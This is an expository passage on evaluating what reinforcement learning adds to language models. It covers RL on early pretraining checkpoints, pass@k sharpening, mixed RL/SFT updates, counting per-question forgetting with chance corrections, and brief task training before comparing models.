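OLMo 2 7B didn't learn arithmetic from correct rewards until it had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that RL could work much earlier. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied RL, SFT, or SFT followed by RL to checkpoints along the way. RL on the 4-billion-token checkpoint raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2 to 18 per cent. From the 10-billion-token checkpoint onward, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL.

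The pretraining data probably explain much of the contrast. Bansal and colleagues used a mix that was about 20 per cent mathematics and included FLAN instruction data, so it was closer to OLMo 2's midtraining mix than to its pretraining mix. Their RL was also much longer, with 32 responses per problem and 10 passes through the data. Their 4-billion-token checkpoint therefore isn't equivalent to an early checkpoint of a model trained on web text, and the result doesn't establish a general threshold for when RL starts to work.

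Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed, depending on the random seed, and the reported figures for those checkpoints come from the successful runs. Bansal and colleagues also showed the base models eight worked examples, because those models couldn't reliably follow instructions, but showed the trained models none. This was sensible, since eight examples gave the base models their best scores, but it means the gain is measured against base models that had examples in their prompts.

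Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH benchmark. Bansal and colleagues tried a model with four times as many weights and, separately, a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on an extra 10 billion tokens of mathematics. The larger model scored better before and after RL but gained no more from it. The model with extra mathematics gained considerably more. A researcher therefore can't assume that RL will add less to a base that has already trained on relevant data.

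#### Whether RL widens or narrows what a model can solve

Much of the argument over RL concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, its pass@1 is 5 per cent and its pass@32 is 81 per cent. If, after training, the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half, pass@1 rises to 50 per cent but pass@32 falls to 50 per cent. Researchers call this sharpening, and several have concluded that RL mostly does this.

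Bansal and colleagues found sharpening only when RL followed SFT. SFT raised pass@32 a lot, and RL then lowered it slightly while continuing to raise pass@1. When they applied RL directly to the pretraining checkpoint, both measures rose. They suggest that SFT on the same questions had already shown the model a solution to each one, leaving RL to refine those solutions.

The two findings use different references. The RL stage sharpened the model relative to the SFT checkpoint, while SFT and RL together widened the range of problems it could solve relative to the pretraining checkpoint. So if a finished reasoning model has a higher pass@32 than its released base, that doesn't show that RL caused the gain. The choice of reference also matters outside mathematics. On six general benchmarks, SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average and direct RL left them about the same, so a loss measured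 from the base could come entirely from SFT.

### When RL has no clear starting point

Asking what RL added assumes there is a checkpoint from just before RL began. Bansal and colleagues cite several methods that use RL during pretraining, for example by having the model write some reasoning before it predicts the next token. A model trained this way from the first update has no "before RL" checkpoint except its random starting weights. If RL began partway through pretraining, there is a checkpoint from just before it, but any later gain also includes the effect of the text the model was trained on after that checkpoint.

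Bansal and colleagues also tested a way to mix RL with SFT. At each step they computed one update from an RL batch and one from an SFT batch, starting from the same weights, and applied the average:

θ′ = θ + ½[Δ_RL(θ) + Δ_SFT(θ)]

From the second step on, each kind of update starts from weights that the other has already changed, so no saved checkpoint separates the effects of RL from those of SFT. The mixed method had the best pass@32 of the recipes that used one example solution per problem, but its pass@1 was lower than that of RL or SFT alone.

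To measure what RL added to a run that mixes SFT and RL updates, a researcher needs a control branch that repeats the run without the RL updates. The control could apply the SFT updates at full size, as an SFT-only run normally does, or at half size, as the mixed run did. Full-size updates allow a comparison between two recipes that someone might choose between, while half-size updates isolate the effect of the RL updates more closely. The same reasoning applies to RL within pretraining, where the control would train on the same text in the same order without the RL.

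### Giving every checkpoint the same chance

The simplest precaution is to fix the prompt, the number of samples, the temperature, the length limit and the rule for extracting answers before comparing any checkpoints. If a base model works only with example answers in the prompt, it helps to test the finished model both with those examples and with its usual prompt. Chan and colleagues warn that examples aren't a perfect control, because a model may copy their format or the pattern of their labels without following the task. Reading a sample of the raw outputs helps here, and would have exposed the invented questions that lowered OLMo 2's score so much.

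Comparing only the best of several training runs can mislead. Mao and colleagues used four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones, so comparing the best run from each group would favor the random rewards. Picking the best run also uses the answer key, even if the training didn't.

#### Counting items gained and lost

An average can hide large changes in both directions. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compare models one question at a time. They define forgetting as the share of questions a model got right before training and wrong afterward, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right.

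Lucky guesses create some of these flips on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model guesses uniformly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer. If its accuracy is a, wrong guesses make up 1 − a, and lucky ones should make up (1 − a)/(k − 1). The share of questions expected to go from a lucky guess to a wrong answer is then

(1 − a_before)(1 − a_after) / (k − 1)

The expected share of questions that change in the other direction by chance is the same. Suppose a model goes from 60 to 70 correct on 100 questions with four options, gaining 25 and losing 15. Chance accounts for 0.4 × 0.3 / 3 = 4% of the questions, or 4, in each direction. Subtracting these leaves 21 gained and 11 lost. The net change is still 10, but the average would not show the 11 losses.

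Harmon and colleagues applied this to nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods. Reasoning training of base models brought large gains in mathematics and logic with little forgetting overall, though it caused moderate losses in general knowledge and large losses on questions about culture. They caution that a flip needn't mean the model learned or lost a fact, because training may only have made existing knowledge easier or harder to draw out.

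They also sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would change between two runs of the same checkpoint. A question that a model gets right half the time will go from right to wrong in a quarter of repeated pairs. Running the reference twice and comparing the answers shows how many flips to expect without any training, and it doesn't require assuming that guesses are uniform.

#### Brief identical training before the test

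Some models may know a test's format better than others, whatever prompt is used. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, deal with this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. They split 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, by whether they were trained before or after November 2023, around when developers began to mention in technical reports that pretraining included instruction data and question-answering formats.

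For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models for three passes on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models gained far more from this training, which reduced the newer models' lead to about half a point on each test, no longer a statistically significant difference.

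To check the method, the researchers created an artificial lead by training some of the older models on the task data, which put those models 8.6 points ahead on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. Training both groups again cut each lead to 0.6 points. In another test, on two benchmarks that score the probability a model assigns to each answer, the newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Memorized test questions probably don't explain a lead that appears only in the new format.

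The same adjustment suits a comparison of checkpoints. Let E be the brief task training, R the reference and T the finished model. The adjusted estimate is

m(E(T)) − m(E(R))

and it leaves out much of the difference that comes from one model knowing the task format better. It's best to report it beside the ordinary difference, m(T) − m(R), because users meet the finished model without the extra training. If the ordinary gain is 50 points and the adjusted gain is 15, the other 35 points are within easy reach of the reference.

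The adjustment has limits. A few hundred thousand worked examples can teach a skill as well as elicit it, the same problem that control tasks address for probes. Brief training can also restore a model's recall of leaked test answers, as in the contamination experiment, so the test questions should be new. The adjustment also won't remove every difference between checkpoints. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, identical SFT widened the gap between models trained with a complete learning rate schedule and checkpoints cut from a longer run, so a pre-anneal reference would still need its own anneal before the task training.
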